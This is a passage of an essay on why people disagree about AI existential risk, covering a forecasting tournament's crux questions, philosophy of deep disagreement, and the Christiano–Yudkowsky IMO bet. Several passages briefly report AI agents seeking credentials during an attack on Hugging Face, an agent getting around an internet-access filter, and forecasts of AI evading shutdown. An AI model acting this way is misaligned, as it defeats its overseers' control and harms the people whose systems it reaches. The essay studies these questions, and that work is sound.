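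At the end, participants named the three best arguments on each side, and the two groups' lists matched fairly well. Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that misunderstanding wasn't the main cause of the disagreement, though they allow that real understanding may take more than a good summary. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary on the EA Forum noticed that the skeptics' account of the concerned position left out an argument the concerned group had listed, that many things must go right for humanity to survive.

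### How to measure a crux

Unlike Ruth and Owen when they looked for a double crux, the participants had to find events that would either happen or not by a given date, usually 2030. The institute then scored each event in two ways.

The *value of information* measures how far the answer to a question is expected to move one person's credence. Suppose Ruth's credence in existential catastrophe is 20% and Owen's is 1%, and the question is whether, by 2030, an AI system will escape its developer's control and keep running for a month. Ruth thinks this is 25% likely. Her credence in catastrophe would rise to 35% if it happened and fall to 15% if it didn't. Owen thinks it is 10% likely, and his credence would rise to 6.4% or fall to 0.4%. These numbers are consistent with their current credences, since 0.25 × 35 + 0.75 × 15 = 20 and 0.1 × 6.4 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 1.

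On average, Ruth can expect to move by 0.25 × 15 + 0.75 × 5 = 7.5 percentage points, and Owen by about 1.1. But percentage points make Owen look more stubborn than he is, because a yes would multiply his credence by more than six. The institute therefore uses a logarithmic scale, on which a change of one percentage point counts for more when a credence is near zero than when it is near 20%. If an answer moves someone from p to q, the size of the move is

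q × log(q / p) + (1 − q) × log((1 − q) / (1 − p)),

with logarithms to base 10. Averaging over the two answers gives a value of information of about 0.0093 for Ruth and 0.0038 for Owen. The institute also compares this with the most a person could learn, which is what an infallible oracle would teach her by saying whether the catastrophe will happen. The question is worth 4.3% of an oracle to Ruth and 15.6% to Owen. He learns less in absolute terms, but he was nearly certain already, so he had less to learn.

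The *value of discrimination* measures how far the answer is expected to narrow the gap between two people. Ruth and Owen are now 19 points apart. A yes would put them 28.6 points apart and a no would put them 14.6 points apart. To average these, the institute needs one probability for the event, so it takes the geometric mean of the two people's odds. Ruth's odds are 1 to 3 and Owen's are 1 to 9, which gives odds of about 1 to 5.2, or a probability of 16.1%. The expected gap is then

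0.161 × 28.6 + 0.839 × 14.6 ≈ 16.9 points.

So they expect the gap to shrink by about 2.1 points, or 11%. The institute's published scores also use a logarithmic measure of disagreement, based on how much each person's accuracy would improve by adopting the other's number if the other were right. On that scale, the question removes about 8% of the disagreement.

Ruth and Owen expect to get closer only because they disagree about how likely the escape is. If they agreed on its probability, the martingale property would keep Ruth's average future credence at 20% and Owen's at 1%, so the average gap would still be 19 points. A question can close a gap completely only if two people disagree about what the answer will be but agree about what it would mean, like the swimmers who disagreed about crocodiles. Ruth and Owen disagree about both, so if an AI does escape, they will still be nearly 29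 points apart about what comes next.

### The best question closed a twentieth of the gap

Participants and staff came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes. The institute turned the most promising into 33 questions on which people spent about ten minutes each, and four more on which they spent about an hour. The table shows some of these questions. Each figure is a group's median, so the figures in a row may come from different people.

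| Event by 2030 | Skeptical: chance | Skeptical: credence if it happens | Concerned: chance | Concerned: credence if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that leading AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 1% | 1% | 25% | 25% |
| AI causes two disasters, the second much worse | 0.25% | 1.3% | 5% | 17% |
| Two major powers at war for at least a year | 2% | 0.2% | 11.5% | 40% |
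| Experts accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 0.1% | 5% | 2% |
| The median superforecaster gives extinction from AI at least 5% | 5% | 1% | 30% | 28% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their credence | 3% | 0.1% | 20% | 6% |

The question about evaluators did the most to reduce disagreement. It asked whether METR, then called ARC Evals, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models had all three abilities in the wild. Counting the quick and the longer version, it was the best crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of one skeptic and one concerned participant.

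Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate its effect with a typical pair, whom they call Blake and Yael. Blake's credence in catastrophe was 0.2% and Yael's was 22.9%. Yael saw a 31.5% chance that the evaluators would find the abilities, and would move to 30.5% if they did and 19.4% if they didn't. Blake saw a 15% chance, and would move only to 0.22% if they did and 0.196% if they didn't. On the logarithmic measure, the answer is expected to remove 5.35% of their disagreement. The gap between their credences is expected to shrink by about one percentage point.

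Nearly all of this comes from Yael. If evaluators make no such finding by 2030, Yael will be somewhat relieved and Blake's view will be unchanged. If they do find the abilities, the two will disagree more than they do today. The median skeptic would react much more than Blake, going from 0.1% to 1%, but gives the finding only a 1% chance, so that reaction adds little to the average.

A very low credence also limits how much someone can expect to change her mind. Someone with a credence of 0.1% can't consistently give herself more than a 10% chance of ending up at 1% or above, because her average expected future credence would then exceed 0.1%. So a skeptic can truthfully say that some evidence would persuade her, but to be consistent she must also expect not to see it.

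Rosenberg and colleagues offer other reasons for the small effect. Events by 2030 are only limited evidence about the seventy years after it, and the participants may have missed better questions. The summary on the EA Forum adds that two people who disagree a lot probably have no single question that would settle much of their disagreement, or they would already disagree less. The swimmers are a counterexample, since one look into the lake would settle their disagreement, but the argument is more plausible for people who have just spent eight weeks searching for such a question. Nobody asked the participants how they would react to several answers together. Five answers that would each reduce a disagreement by 5% could together reduce it by a quarter, or by hardly more than 5% if the events tend to happen together.

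Several topics that people often argue about in public turned out not to be cruxes. For the median member of both groups, there was no value of information in learning whether American economic growth would average 4% a year up to 2030, or whether the United States would require tests before AI systems go into use. Some of these results may reflect clumsy questions. For instance, both groups thought instrumental convergence was important, but four published demonstrations of it would not have changed their views, partly because some participants expected such papers to be easy to produce.

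Much faster economic growth mattered to the participants, but they disagreed about what it would show. One of the longer questions was whether world output would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070. The median probability was 43% in the concerned group and 2% in the skeptical group, and every skeptic gave a lower figure than every concerned participant. Ten of the 22 participants thought such growth would be a bad sign for humanity, eight thought it would be a good sign, and four thought it would be neither. Some took it as evidence that people could control very powerful AI, others as evidence that very powerful AI was on its way. A boom would therefore widen the disagreement between some of these people, as one good safety result did between Ruth and Owen.

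### Whose change of mind would count?

Among the questions that would resolve by 2030, the most informative for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. For the skeptics, it was whether the tournament's superforecasters would become much more worried. For the concerned group, it was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would say that the probability they gave to catastrophe had halved.

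If the alignment researchers did so, the median concerned participant would drop to 6%, but the median skeptic wouldn't move. A skeptic called Gus explained that these researchers seemed to think very differently, so whatever changed their minds might not change Gus's. The concerned group paid slightly more attention to the other side's authorities, but superforecasters still influenced them far less than alignment researchers did.

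Rosenberg and colleagues doubt that people were planning to copy their friends. More likely, each participant reasoned that if people with good judgment became worried, something worrying must have happened. This reasoning is sensible, but it depends on a view about who has good judgment, and the two groups didn't share one. Such a view is an auxiliary assumption, like free-market supporters' distrust of climate scientists. The lack of a shared view also explains why a question about the researchers is likely to divide people. A concerned participant called Riley would raise a 30% forecast to about 34% if the researchers failed to become more hopeful, an outcome both sides thought more likely than not. A skeptic called Claire would stay at 0.0000001% either way.

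### Four disagreements about the longer run

Since events up to 2030 explained so little of the disagreement, Rosenberg and colleagues also looked at what the groups expected to happen after that. They name four main sources of disagreement, and assumptions about human behaviour matter much more in some than in others.

One disagreement is about how long it will take for AI to become far more capable than people in every relevant domain. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among the skeptics and 88% in the concerned group. But when the institute asked when AI would replace humans as the main force determining the future, the skeptics' median answer was 2450 and the concerned group's was 2045. Some of the skeptics' reasons were technical, such as the difficulty of building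 robots. Part of the disagreement is about human behaviour, because the skeptics also argued that people may cling to old technology or decide against using the new one. The median skeptic gave a 20.4% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 without wide deployment, compared with 4% in the concerned group.

Another disagreement is over how often AI systems would develop goals that lead to human extinction. This is mainly a question about machines, but people argued about it using analogies with humans and animals. Blake asked who in their right mind would hunt down every last cockroach, and a skeptic called Ash pointed out that predators avoid fights they don't need. The concerned group answered that an AI could kill everyone as a side effect of using the Earth's resources for something else. A reader who rejected all the analogies would still have to decide how common such goals are.

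The groups also disagreed about whether killing every living person would remain difficult for an advanced AI. That depends mostly on weapons, biology and where people live, and very little on anyone's motives. Their disagreement went beyond whether a few people would survive on remote islands, since their median probabilities that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within five years were still 32% and 1%.

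**How well society would respond** to dangerous AI is the only one of the four directly about human behaviour. Blake thought people had a stronger collective instinct for self-preservation than the other side assumed. Teshi, a concerned participant, thought the leading laboratories were reckless and failed to take even simple precautions.

The median concerned participant gave an 80% chance that the United States would require testing of AI before deployment by 2030, while the median skeptic gave 10%. On another question about regulation, the skeptics were more confident, by 50% to 36%. These forecasts don't fit the idea that skeptics trust governments and concerned people don't. Skeptics may expect little need for rules because they expect little danger, while concerned participants may think that rules will come but won't be enough. If so, the groups may have similar views of governments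 but disagree about the problem governments will face.

The gap was much smaller when the institute asked about a wider range of harms over a longer period. These harms included extinction, the loss of half the population, and a fall in average well-being below 4 on a ten-point scale. The median concerned participant put the chance of at least one of them happening in the next thousand years at 40%, and the median skeptic put it at 30%. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) singled out this result as surprising.

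Much of the convergence comes from the wider list of outcomes, not from the extra centuries. Before 2100, the medians for these outcomes were 35% and 7.6%, which differ by a factor of less than five. The final medians for existential catastrophe differed by a factor of more than 160. The concerned group thought most of the danger would be over by 2100, while the skeptics expected most of it later, giving 12% to the next century and 20% to the rest of the millennium.

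### How far should you trust a long argument?

Rosenberg and colleagues also found differences that were not specific to AI. The skeptics doubted that arguments with many theoretical steps were much use for forecasting, and they expected the world to keep changing slowly. The concerned group gave such arguments more weight and started instead from the precedent that less intelligent species have often died out after a more intelligent one arrived.

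Teshi's description of the contrast shows how much the answer depends on where you start. A skeptic lists the things that must all happen for humanity to go extinct and multiplies their probabilities. If there are five and each has an even chance, the result is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. A worried person lists the things that must all go right for humanity to survive. If there are five and each has an 80% chance, humanity survives with probability 0.8⁵, or about 33%, and goes extinct with probability 67%. Both calculations are valid, and both people can think of themselves as equally cautious. They disagree about which list describes the world, which they can't settle by multiplying probabilities. The skeptics' summary of the other side left out the worried person's argument.

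Readers on the EA Forum disputed whether this was a difference in worldview. One wrote that we would first need to know whether concerned people also trust long arguments on other subjects, because if they do so only for AI, they may be making an exception for an idea they are attached to. Another suggested that concerned people have to rely on long arguments because they expect a break with the past and must explain why it will come, while a skeptic can point out that nothing like this has ever happened.

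This second explanation seems right, but it doesn't make long arguments more reliable. Another commenter thought it a bad sign that the case hadn't persuaded people with good forecasting records, who had less at stake than researchers whose careers become more important if the danger is real. But those records come mostly from geopolitical questions that resolve within two years. They show that superforecasters are good at judging ordinary change, which doesn't settle the dispute over whether AI will be ordinary.

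### Better questions from interviews

The institute also tested whether interviews could produce better cruxes than the questions people already discuss. In *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. Each interviewee named plausible events that would change their view of extinction from AI and arranged them in a tree, with later events depending on earlier ones. The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions, and eight superforecasters estimated how likely each event was and how it would affect their credence in extinction from AI.

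They compared 13 of these questions with the ten AI questions that had attracted the most forecasters on two public platforms. Nine of the 13 had a higher value of information than any of the ten. Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as those from the platforms. Among questions that resolve between 2050 and 2070, they were eleven times as informative, but the sample was too small to rule out chance.

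The most informative question was about AI causing large numbers of deaths, followed by an ineffectual response. For the superforecasters, it was on average 6.3% as informative as an oracle. The best platform question, about success in making very advanced AI safe, was 0.28% as informative. The top question covers both the harm AI does and how people respond, so a superforecaster who thinks disasters make governments act has a reason to find it informative. A disaster would contradict that belief only if governments failed to deal with it.

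The interviews did well, but against fairly weak competition, since people choose platform questions because they care about the answers rather than because the answers predict extinction. The eight judges were also relatively skeptical. Superforecasters tended to value questions about concrete harm, while experts were more interested in whether researchers had succeeded in aligning AI. Even the best question would leave most of a superforecaster's uncertainty unresolved.

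### How the forecasts look in October 2026

Most of the 2023 cruxes won't resolve until 2030, but some of the tournament's short-term forecasts already have. According to You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, when the forecasts were scored in September 2025, superforecasters had given an average probability of only 9.7% to the results AI reached on a set of benchmarks. The guide dates the start of the tournament to 2023 instead of 2022, so its figure deserves some caution. Superforecasters also expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030, but systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

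Both groups underestimated the pace of progress, and the superforecasters did so by more. A skeptic whose low credence rests on expecting slow progress should now raise it, but a skeptic who relies on the difficulty of killing everyone has much less reason to, because a mathematics medal isn't evidence of how hard that would be.

The events of summer 2026 bear on two of the cruxes. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, many of them sought credentials and shared infrastructure, so they were trying to acquire resources. But the crux about evaluators also requires evaluators to conclude that models can copy themselves and evade shutdown in the wild. METR briefly investigated what the agents did and why, not whether models can do this.

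Another crux was whether a developer would try to disable an AI system that had cost at least $10 million after it showed "power-seeking behavior", defined to include hacking and getting around a developer's restrictions. In 2023 the median skeptic gave this a 5% chance and the median concerned participant gave it 30%. It may already have happened. In September 2026 OpenAI stopped a training run because an agent had got around a filter on its internet access. The model very probably cost enough to qualify, but it is debatable whether stopping a run counts as disabling a system.

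If an agent getting past a web filter counts, the median skeptic's credence in catastrophe should double, from 0.1% to 0.2%. Many skeptics may not change their credence, because they had not imagined a case like this. Rosenberg and colleagues foresaw this problem. When reading such a question, someone who thinks dangerous AI is likely will picture an alarming case, while someone who thinks it unlikely will picture a harmless one that meets the wording. They can then answer differently even though they would react identically to the same event.

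The policy questions are further from resolving yes. The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary, so it doesn't meet the condition that the American government require testing. Another question was about an enforced six-month international pause, but OpenAI paused only some of its own work, and did so voluntarily. In 2023 the two groups' median forecasts for the international pause were 5% and 3%.

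### How much can 22 people show?

The institute chose participants because they disagreed, so the distance between the groups doesn't measure how divided experts are in general. The project's funder, which is also interested in AI risk, recommended some of the concerned group, and a different foundation might have recommended different people. All the concerned participants were domain experts and nearly all the skeptics were superforecasters, so the effect of knowing about AI can't be separated from the effects of professional training or personality. For example, the skeptics worked longer hours and met more deadlines, and nobody knows whether such traits affect views on AI.

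With eleven people in a group, most differences between questions could also be due to chance, though the evaluators question stayed near the top when Rosenberg and colleagues allowed for this. The Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab* repository contains the code and the forecasts, so anyone can check the calculations.

The conditional forecasts are less reliable than the headline credences. When concerned participants spent ten minutes on the question about two escalating disasters, their median credence in catastrophe if it happened was 37%. When they spent an hour on it, the median was 17%, which meant the disasters would lower their initial credence instead of raising it. Individual answers to the longer version ranged from 6% to 90%. The institute also asked people only for their credence if each event happened, and used that to calculate their credence if it didn't.

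Some people object that probabilities are the wrong way to express ignorance. Rosenberg and colleagues say there is no evidence that anyone can forecast technology well over such long periods, and nobody has data that could distinguish Claire's one in a billion from the median skeptic's one in a thousand. But on the logarithmic measure, Riley's disagreement with Claire is more than three times as large as with someone at one in a thousand, though both gaps are about 30 percentage points. A person who doesn't know might do better to give a range. If Ruth said "somewhere between 1% and 40%", she and Owen might not disagree.

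But a range makes it harder to calculate how valuable an answer would be to someone, or to notice that she expects to change her mind in a particular direction. The numbers showed that public argument about short-term growth was irrelevant for these people, and that some of them reacted to politics more than they had predicted. Both findings hold even if a credence of 0.1% should have been 0.01%.

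For some decisions, the exact probability may not matter. One skeptic wrote that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying should lead to the same policies as a 25% chance, because both are far too high. For anyone who agrees, the difference between those two probabilities isn't a crux for what governments should do.

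## When does arguing about foundations stop being useful?

After eight weeks of discussion, the forecasters in the 2023 study could summarize each other's views fairly well, but they still disagreed almost as much as before. They may have lacked evidence. But some philosophers think that certain disagreements would survive any amount of evidence, because the two sides have too little in common to argue from.

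### When the background is in dispute

In *The Logic of Deep Disagreements* (2005, first published in 1985), Fogelin describes a man on a shopping trip who says he is taking a certain road because he wants to pick up the fish last. Someone tells him to leave the supermarket until last instead, so that the ice cream doesn't melt. They can argue about this because they agree on many things that neither mentions, such as where the shops are and that nobody wants rotten fish. People in such a conversation also agree on how to settle questions of fact. If two baseball fans disagree about who hit more triples last year, they look it up. Fogelin calls an exchange *normal* when people share these background beliefs, preferences and procedures.

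In a *deep disagreement*, the background itself is in dispute. Fogelin took the idea from Ludwig Wittgenstein's *On Certainty*, which compares some propositions to hinges. We can doubt other things only because we don't doubt these, just as a door can swing only if its hinges stay fixed. Wittgenstein imagined people who consult an oracle instead of a physicist. He thought we could give them reasons to prefer physics, but that our reasons would eventually run out and we could then only try to persuade them, as missionaries do when they convert people.

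A disagreement can be heated, or last for years, without being deep. If Owen ignored good evidence out of stubbornness, an impartial observer could point this out. In a deep disagreement, both people may be unbiased, consistent and careful. Fogelin's main example is the dispute over racial quotas. Opponents object that quotas help some people who never suffered from discrimination and burden others who never gained from it. Supporters answer that prejudice targeted a group, so that group has a claim against the group that discriminated. The two sides could agree on all the history and statistics and still disagree about whether groups can have moral claims, and Fogelin saw no way to settle that disagreement.

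He also doubted that bringing the hidden beliefs into the open and discussing them would help. He argued that the source of a deep disagreement is a whole system of beliefs, examples and habits that support one another. If he is right, double crux will fail in these cases, because it depends on finding one belief that a person could give up on its own.

### Do reasons really run out?

Fogelin's paper started a long debate. Lugg (1986) replied in *Deep Disagreement and Informal Logic* that there was no cause for alarm, while Davson-Galle (1992) agreed with Fogelin in *Arguing, Arguments, and Deep Disagreements* that some disagreements could be impossible to resolve rationally.

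Larry Wright separates Fogelin's modest claim, that argument can't settle some disputes, from his radical claim that nothing rational can settle them. Ruth might come to trust a company's managers after working with its safety team for a year, even though no argument for trusting them would have started from premises she accepted. Her change of mind could still be reasonable.

Feldman (2005), in *Deep Disagreement, Rational Resolutions, and Critical Thinking*, rejects the radical claim. In his view, two people resolve a disagreement rationally if they both see that their evidence favours neither side and suspend judgment. That may be the right response to the evidence, but it doesn't help a legislature decide how to vote.

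In *Wittgenstein and the logic of deep disagreement*, Godden discusses cases, many of them from Wittgenstein, in which reason does help. It might also help with the oracle. If the people who consult it want their ships to come home, they could compare how many ships return after sailing on its advice with how many return after sailing on a weather forecast. Wittgenstein might ask whether counting ships already assumes our standards of evidence. But most people who consult an oracle care about how things turn out, so the two sides can count outcomes that matter to both.

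### Are disputes about human nature deep?

Ruth and Owen's disagreement about firms is normal by Fogelin's standard because they share a procedure for settling it, even though disputes about human nature seem likely to be deep, since people rarely change their minds about it and can fit almost any story into the view they already hold. Ruth and Owen agreed on which developers to follow, what would count as holding back a product, and how the results should change their credences, and they are now waiting for the results.

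Someone who believes that all human action is selfish is a harder case. If you tell her about a man who drowned while saving a stranger, she may answer that he wanted to avoid feeling guilty. No observation could count against her belief, so it works like one of Wittgenstein's hinges. For the same reason, though, it doesn't help her predict what a company will do. If she would call a firm selfish whether it recalled a faulty heater or hid the fault, she needs some other belief to predict which it will do, and she can test that one. A view of human nature that fits every outcome equally well can't be a crux for a forecast about AI.

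Other beliefs about people do make different predictions, but only about situations that haven't happened yet. For example, nobody has seen how a government responds to a machine that can outwit it. Two people may argue about this for years without disagreeing deeply, because both would accept the answer if they saw it happen.

Disagreements about what counts as a good reason come closer to being deep. The skeptical forecasters gave little weight to long theoretical arguments, and the concerned group gave them more. Settling this by comparing forecasting records would mean using the skeptics' standard. Values are another likely source of deep disagreement, as Fogelin noted in a footnote about preferences. Two people could agree on every forecast and still disagree about whether to prevent machines from replacing humanity, if one regards the machines as our descendants and the other regards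 the replacement as extinction.

Adams (2005), in *Knowing when Disagreements are Deep*, asks how people can tell that their disagreement is deep. To the people in it, a deep disagreement may feel just like one in which nobody has thought of the right question yet. People who wrongly decide that theirs is deep will stop looking for that question, so it seems better to assume at first that a disagreement is ordinary.

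### The 2021 conversations

In late 2021 the AI safety nonprofit MIRI published a series of long online conversations between its co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and other AI researchers. In one, Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo discussed recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves its own design, and the nature of agents that choose actions for their consequences. Ngo wanted to know what these general theories about intelligence predicted.

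In another conversation, Ngo and Yudkowsky talked about GPT-3, an early large language model. Ngo asked whether, between about 2008 and 2015, Yudkowsky had predicted what AI would be able to do before it became as generally capable as people. Yudkowsky couldn't recall any specific predictions, and said that on his view he wasn't supposed to know such things except in rare flashes. Ngo proposed an experiment in which someone at the 10th percentile of intelligence would study an economics textbook for a month and then compete with GPT-3 on questions about inflation and prices. Yudkowsky objected that GPT-3 hadn't learned from a textbook, and said that for a fair comparison the person should read a thousand Reddit arguments about inflation and practise writing more of them.

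Ngo then imagined a later model that could debate an economics professor competently. Yudkowsky said a model could do that with arguments it had read online and still be unable to do science. Even a model passing peer review would have proved little to him, because he thinks much academic publishing just rearranges phrases and adds nothing to knowledge. Ngo said this position was reasonable but made it harder to find tests on which they would make opposing predictions.

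Yudkowsky's low opinion of universities was therefore one reason they couldn't test his theory of intelligence. His opinion of business had a similar effect. He expected AI to do little for economic growth before it overtook people, partly because he thought most chief executives would take an easy profit rather than attempt anything more ambitious. He also worried that explaining his specific ideas about how to build very capable AI would be harmful if they were right, and that an argument based on them would be unsound if they were wrong.

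Paul Christiano expected AI to transform the economy before it became overwhelmingly powerful, while Yudkowsky thought it might leap past people with little warning. They also disagreed about past advances such as AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players. In a transcript on the EA Forum, Christiano says Yudkowsky seems to overestimate how big a jump AlphaGo was. Christiano thinks it improved quickly because hardly anyone had invested in the problem before.

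*MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism*, which summarizes some of these discussions, observes that the participants tended to talk past each other and had trouble finding cruxes. They also expected fairly similar things in the near future. Yudkowsky named some events that he thought were more likely on Christiano's view, such as the world economy doubling within a four-year period before the world ends. Christiano was happy to bet on rapid growth, but noted that Yudkowsky could hardly win such a bet until the end of the world was close.

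### A bet on the Mathematical Olympiad

Christiano and Yudkowsky did find one disagreement that could be settled by a fixed date. Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) records their forecasts about the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest of six problems for school students. Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI built before one of the contests from 2022 to 2025 would be able to win a gold medal at it. Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance that an AI with this ability would exist by the end of 2025. Christiano had started at 4%, but doubled his figure after looking through past contests and seeing that four solved problems were enough for gold in some years. He kept 4% as the chance of an AI solving the most difficult problem in one of the contests from 2022 to 2025.

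OpenAI announced its gold-medal-level result on 19 July 2025. According to the announcement, quoted in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025), an experimental language model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or the internet, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language.

Christiano wrote on the page of a prediction market, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, that the largest source of confusion was the slightly different deadlines of the two forecasts. He hoped his more precise wording would be used to resolve both the bet and the market. According to a later comment on his original post, the market resolved yes and he confirmed the result. The medal didn't settle his 4% forecast, because a contestant can win gold without solving the hardest problem.

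Christiano had worked out in advance that Yudkowsky would earn one bit of credit if an AI won gold, because Yudkowsky had given that event twice the probability, a likelihood ratio of 2 in his favour. If no AI had won gold, the ratio would have been 0.92/0.84, or about 1.1, in Christiano's favour. An observer who started out trusting them equally would need to see 33 similar events in a row fail to happen to reach odds of 20 to 1 for Christiano, but only five in a row happen to pass 20 to 1 for Yudkowsky. Both men had thought the event unlikely, so Yudkowsky was surprised too, though less than Christiano was.

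Christiano also wrote that a gold medal might raise his credence that AI would transform the world by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and his credence in a sudden leap in AI's abilities from 30% to 50%. But he thought the result would mostly test his intuition about theorem proving, a field he had never worked in. The field had hardly any trend to extrapolate and few people had invested in it, so a surprise there would reveal little about whether progress is smooth where investment is heavy. He said that many other questions would have tested this better, but that he and Yudkowsky hadn't been able to find one on which they disagreed.

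Three and a half years later, one commenter had lost track of which theories the bet was supposed to test. Still, the two men had recorded a disagreement that one of them could lose, and Christiano had said beforehand how his views should change if he lost. Most of the other arguments in the series led to nothing comparable.

### Questions behind questions

Some conversations about foundations never end because every answer raises another question. Ruth asks why Owen thinks firms fear blame, and he says people care about their reputations. She asks why he believes that, and he talks about evolution. Ancient skeptics turned this into a general argument, which Machuca discusses in *Disagreement* as Agrippa's trilemma. If you keep asking for reasons, the other person must give new ones forever, argue in a circle, or stop at something he merely assumes.

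The trilemma applies to every belief, including those that Ruth and Owen share, so it can't show that his view of firms is worse than hers. It also suggests they should stop before they reach the foundations. Each step back should bring them to something easier to check than the claim they started with. Evolutionary theories of reputation are much harder to test than the behaviour of a dozen companies, so they have already gone back too far and should return to the companies.

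People also invent cruxes after the fact. Machuca cites psychological evidence that people often make up reasons for their judgments without realizing it. A person may sincerely say that a new result confirms what she always thought, though she would have said the same about the opposite result.

The 2021 conversations show how easily such doubts arise. In a transcript on the EA Forum, Yudkowsky wrote that a report about EfficientZero, a program that learned to play Atari games, seemed, if true, to falsify Christiano's view as applied to current AI. He may have been right, but he said this after hearing the result, so a reader can't tell how surprising it should have been on either view. Two weeks earlier he had pointed out a small piece of evidence for Christiano, so he wasn't only collecting evidence for his own side. Christiano had wanted predictions on record so that in five years they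 wouldn't both claim that events had supported them.

### "You only think that because..."

People who have run out of arguments often start explaining what led their opponents to the wrong view. In *The Psychology of AI Doom*, published in The Batch, the computer scientist Andrew Ng asks why some people who know a lot about AI warn of human extinction. He suggests that large companies want governments to burden their competitors, and that founders can impress investors by saying their technology is powerful enough to destroy the world. Others may hope to sell help in complying with new safety laws. He has also seen people start with mild warnings and become more alarmist as they received attention and praise.

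All of these incentives could exist even if the danger is real. There are also incentives to play down the danger, since a company that sells AI can lose money if people fear it. Ng acknowledges that any particular person's motives are hard to guess, so when he argues about a policy he usually discusses only its effects. He values knowing people's motives mainly because it helps him sympathize with them and predict what they will do.

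Robin Hanson suggested that the single factor that best explains disagreement about AI risk is how far people see AI as "them" rather than "us". One reader of his blog accused him of psychologizing legitimate concerns. Another said that a single scale from "us" to "them" leaves out what worries people most, which is how many kinds of mind are possible and how few would share our values. A third couldn't see how the theory should change anyone's forecast of whether fewer than 5,000 humans would survive.

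The third objection seems decisive if Hanson's diagnosis is meant as a reason to lower the forecast. People who see AI as alien may be quicker to notice a threat or to imagine one, and the theory doesn't show which. The theory does help explain why some people wouldn't mind the outcome that others fear, so it may identify a difference in values.

Motives are good evidence when you are relying on someone's word. Suppose a chief executive announces that her company's next model could be dangerous. Ruth thinks there is an 80% chance that she would say this if it were true and a 20% chance if it weren't, so the likelihood ratio is 4. Owen then shows Ruth that such announcements attract investors. If Ruth raises the 20% to 60% as a result, the ratio falls to about 1.3, and the announcement becomes much weaker evidence. But the ratio is still above 1, so Owen hasn't given Ruth any reason to think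 the model is safe. If the company publishes tests that other people can repeat, the chief executive's motives hardly matter.

Motives are also relevant when the dispute is about them. Ruth and Owen disagree about what managers will do, so they have to discuss what managers want. It would be different if Owen answered Ruth's evidence about managers by saying that she only believes it because of her father. Fogelin notes that someone who accuses another person of bias has to show which facts that person has suppressed. Owen should also apply his suspicion to himself, as Hanson's work on the origins of priors requires. Machuca reports that people wrongly believe they are less prone to bias than others.

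### Would the answer change what you do?

Ruth and Owen can often stop arguing before they agree. Suppose a proposed rule would require outside tests of powerful models and halve the yearly chance of an accident that costs $100 billion. Ruth puts that chance at 20% and Owen puts it at 5%. The rule would prevent an average of $10 billion in damage a year by her estimate and $2.5 billion by his. If it costs $2 billion a year, both should support it, and they don't need to settle who is right about the danger. If it costs $5 billion a year, she should vote for it and he should vote against it, so they should keep arguing.

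People can also support the same measure for different reasons. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this an *incompletely theorized agreement*. He argued that judges often agree on how to decide a case without agreeing on a theory of the law, and that this allows people with very different principles to live under the same legal system. In 2021, Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas applied the idea to the division in AI policy between people who worry about present harms, such as unfair algorithms, and people who worry about far more powerful future systems. They argued that the two groups could work together on policies both wanted without first settling which problem was more important.

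Political campaigns already bring together groups that may support the same AI policies for different reasons. According to Attack of the Fanboy, a teachers' union, a body of Christian leaders and a group of progressive Democrats helped draft a declaration on AI. SpaceWar reports that a campaign by the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with risks from technology, included labels on AI-generated content and a ban on legal personhood for AI. A pastor might oppose personhood because he thinks only humans have souls, and a union official might oppose it because she wants companies to remain responsible for their machines, but neither would have to convince the other.

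Such agreements can break down when someone has to apply the measure to a new case. Ruth and Owen might both support a law that makes developers publish their safety tests, Ruth because she distrusts firms and Owen because it lets good firms prove themselves. If a firm with an excellent record then asks to keep one test secret because publishing it could help criminals, Owen would probably allow it and Ruth would probably suspect an excuse. Their reasons now matter, but the question is much narrower than whether firms can be trusted in general.

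Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, also hope to turn polarized debates into work on concrete strategies. They propose two broad aims: a society in which people keep meaningful control over their lives alongside AI, and international arrangements stable enough for that society to be built. Many people could accept both aims, but anyone who writes them into law will have to decide what counts as meaningful control.

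### What two opposing groups signed

*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) sets out eleven points on which writers of two 2025 forecasts agree, though one forecast predicts rapid takeover and the other gradual change. It was published in November 2025 on the blog of the magazine Asterisk and grew out of a workshop that July. Three of its co-authors spent two days there looking for strong disagreements about the near future and, to their surprise, found none.

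The authors agree on several points about policy. They think that nobody has solved AI alignment and that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. They oppose giving current AI independent control over critical systems such as nuclear weapons. They want independent auditors to examine powerful models during and after training, and they want whistleblowers to have stronger protection. They think that very rapid progress in secret would be dangerous and that governments should watch for it.

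The two sides reached these agreements while keeping their different reasons. Narayanan and Kapoor think that other ways of controlling AI can provide much of the protection needed if alignment fails. Kokotajlo and his colleagues accept this for weaker systems but expect those controls to fail against AI that is far more capable than people. Both sides can therefore support the same audits today. They would disagree if an audit found that a very capable model was misaligned but its controls seemed to be working.

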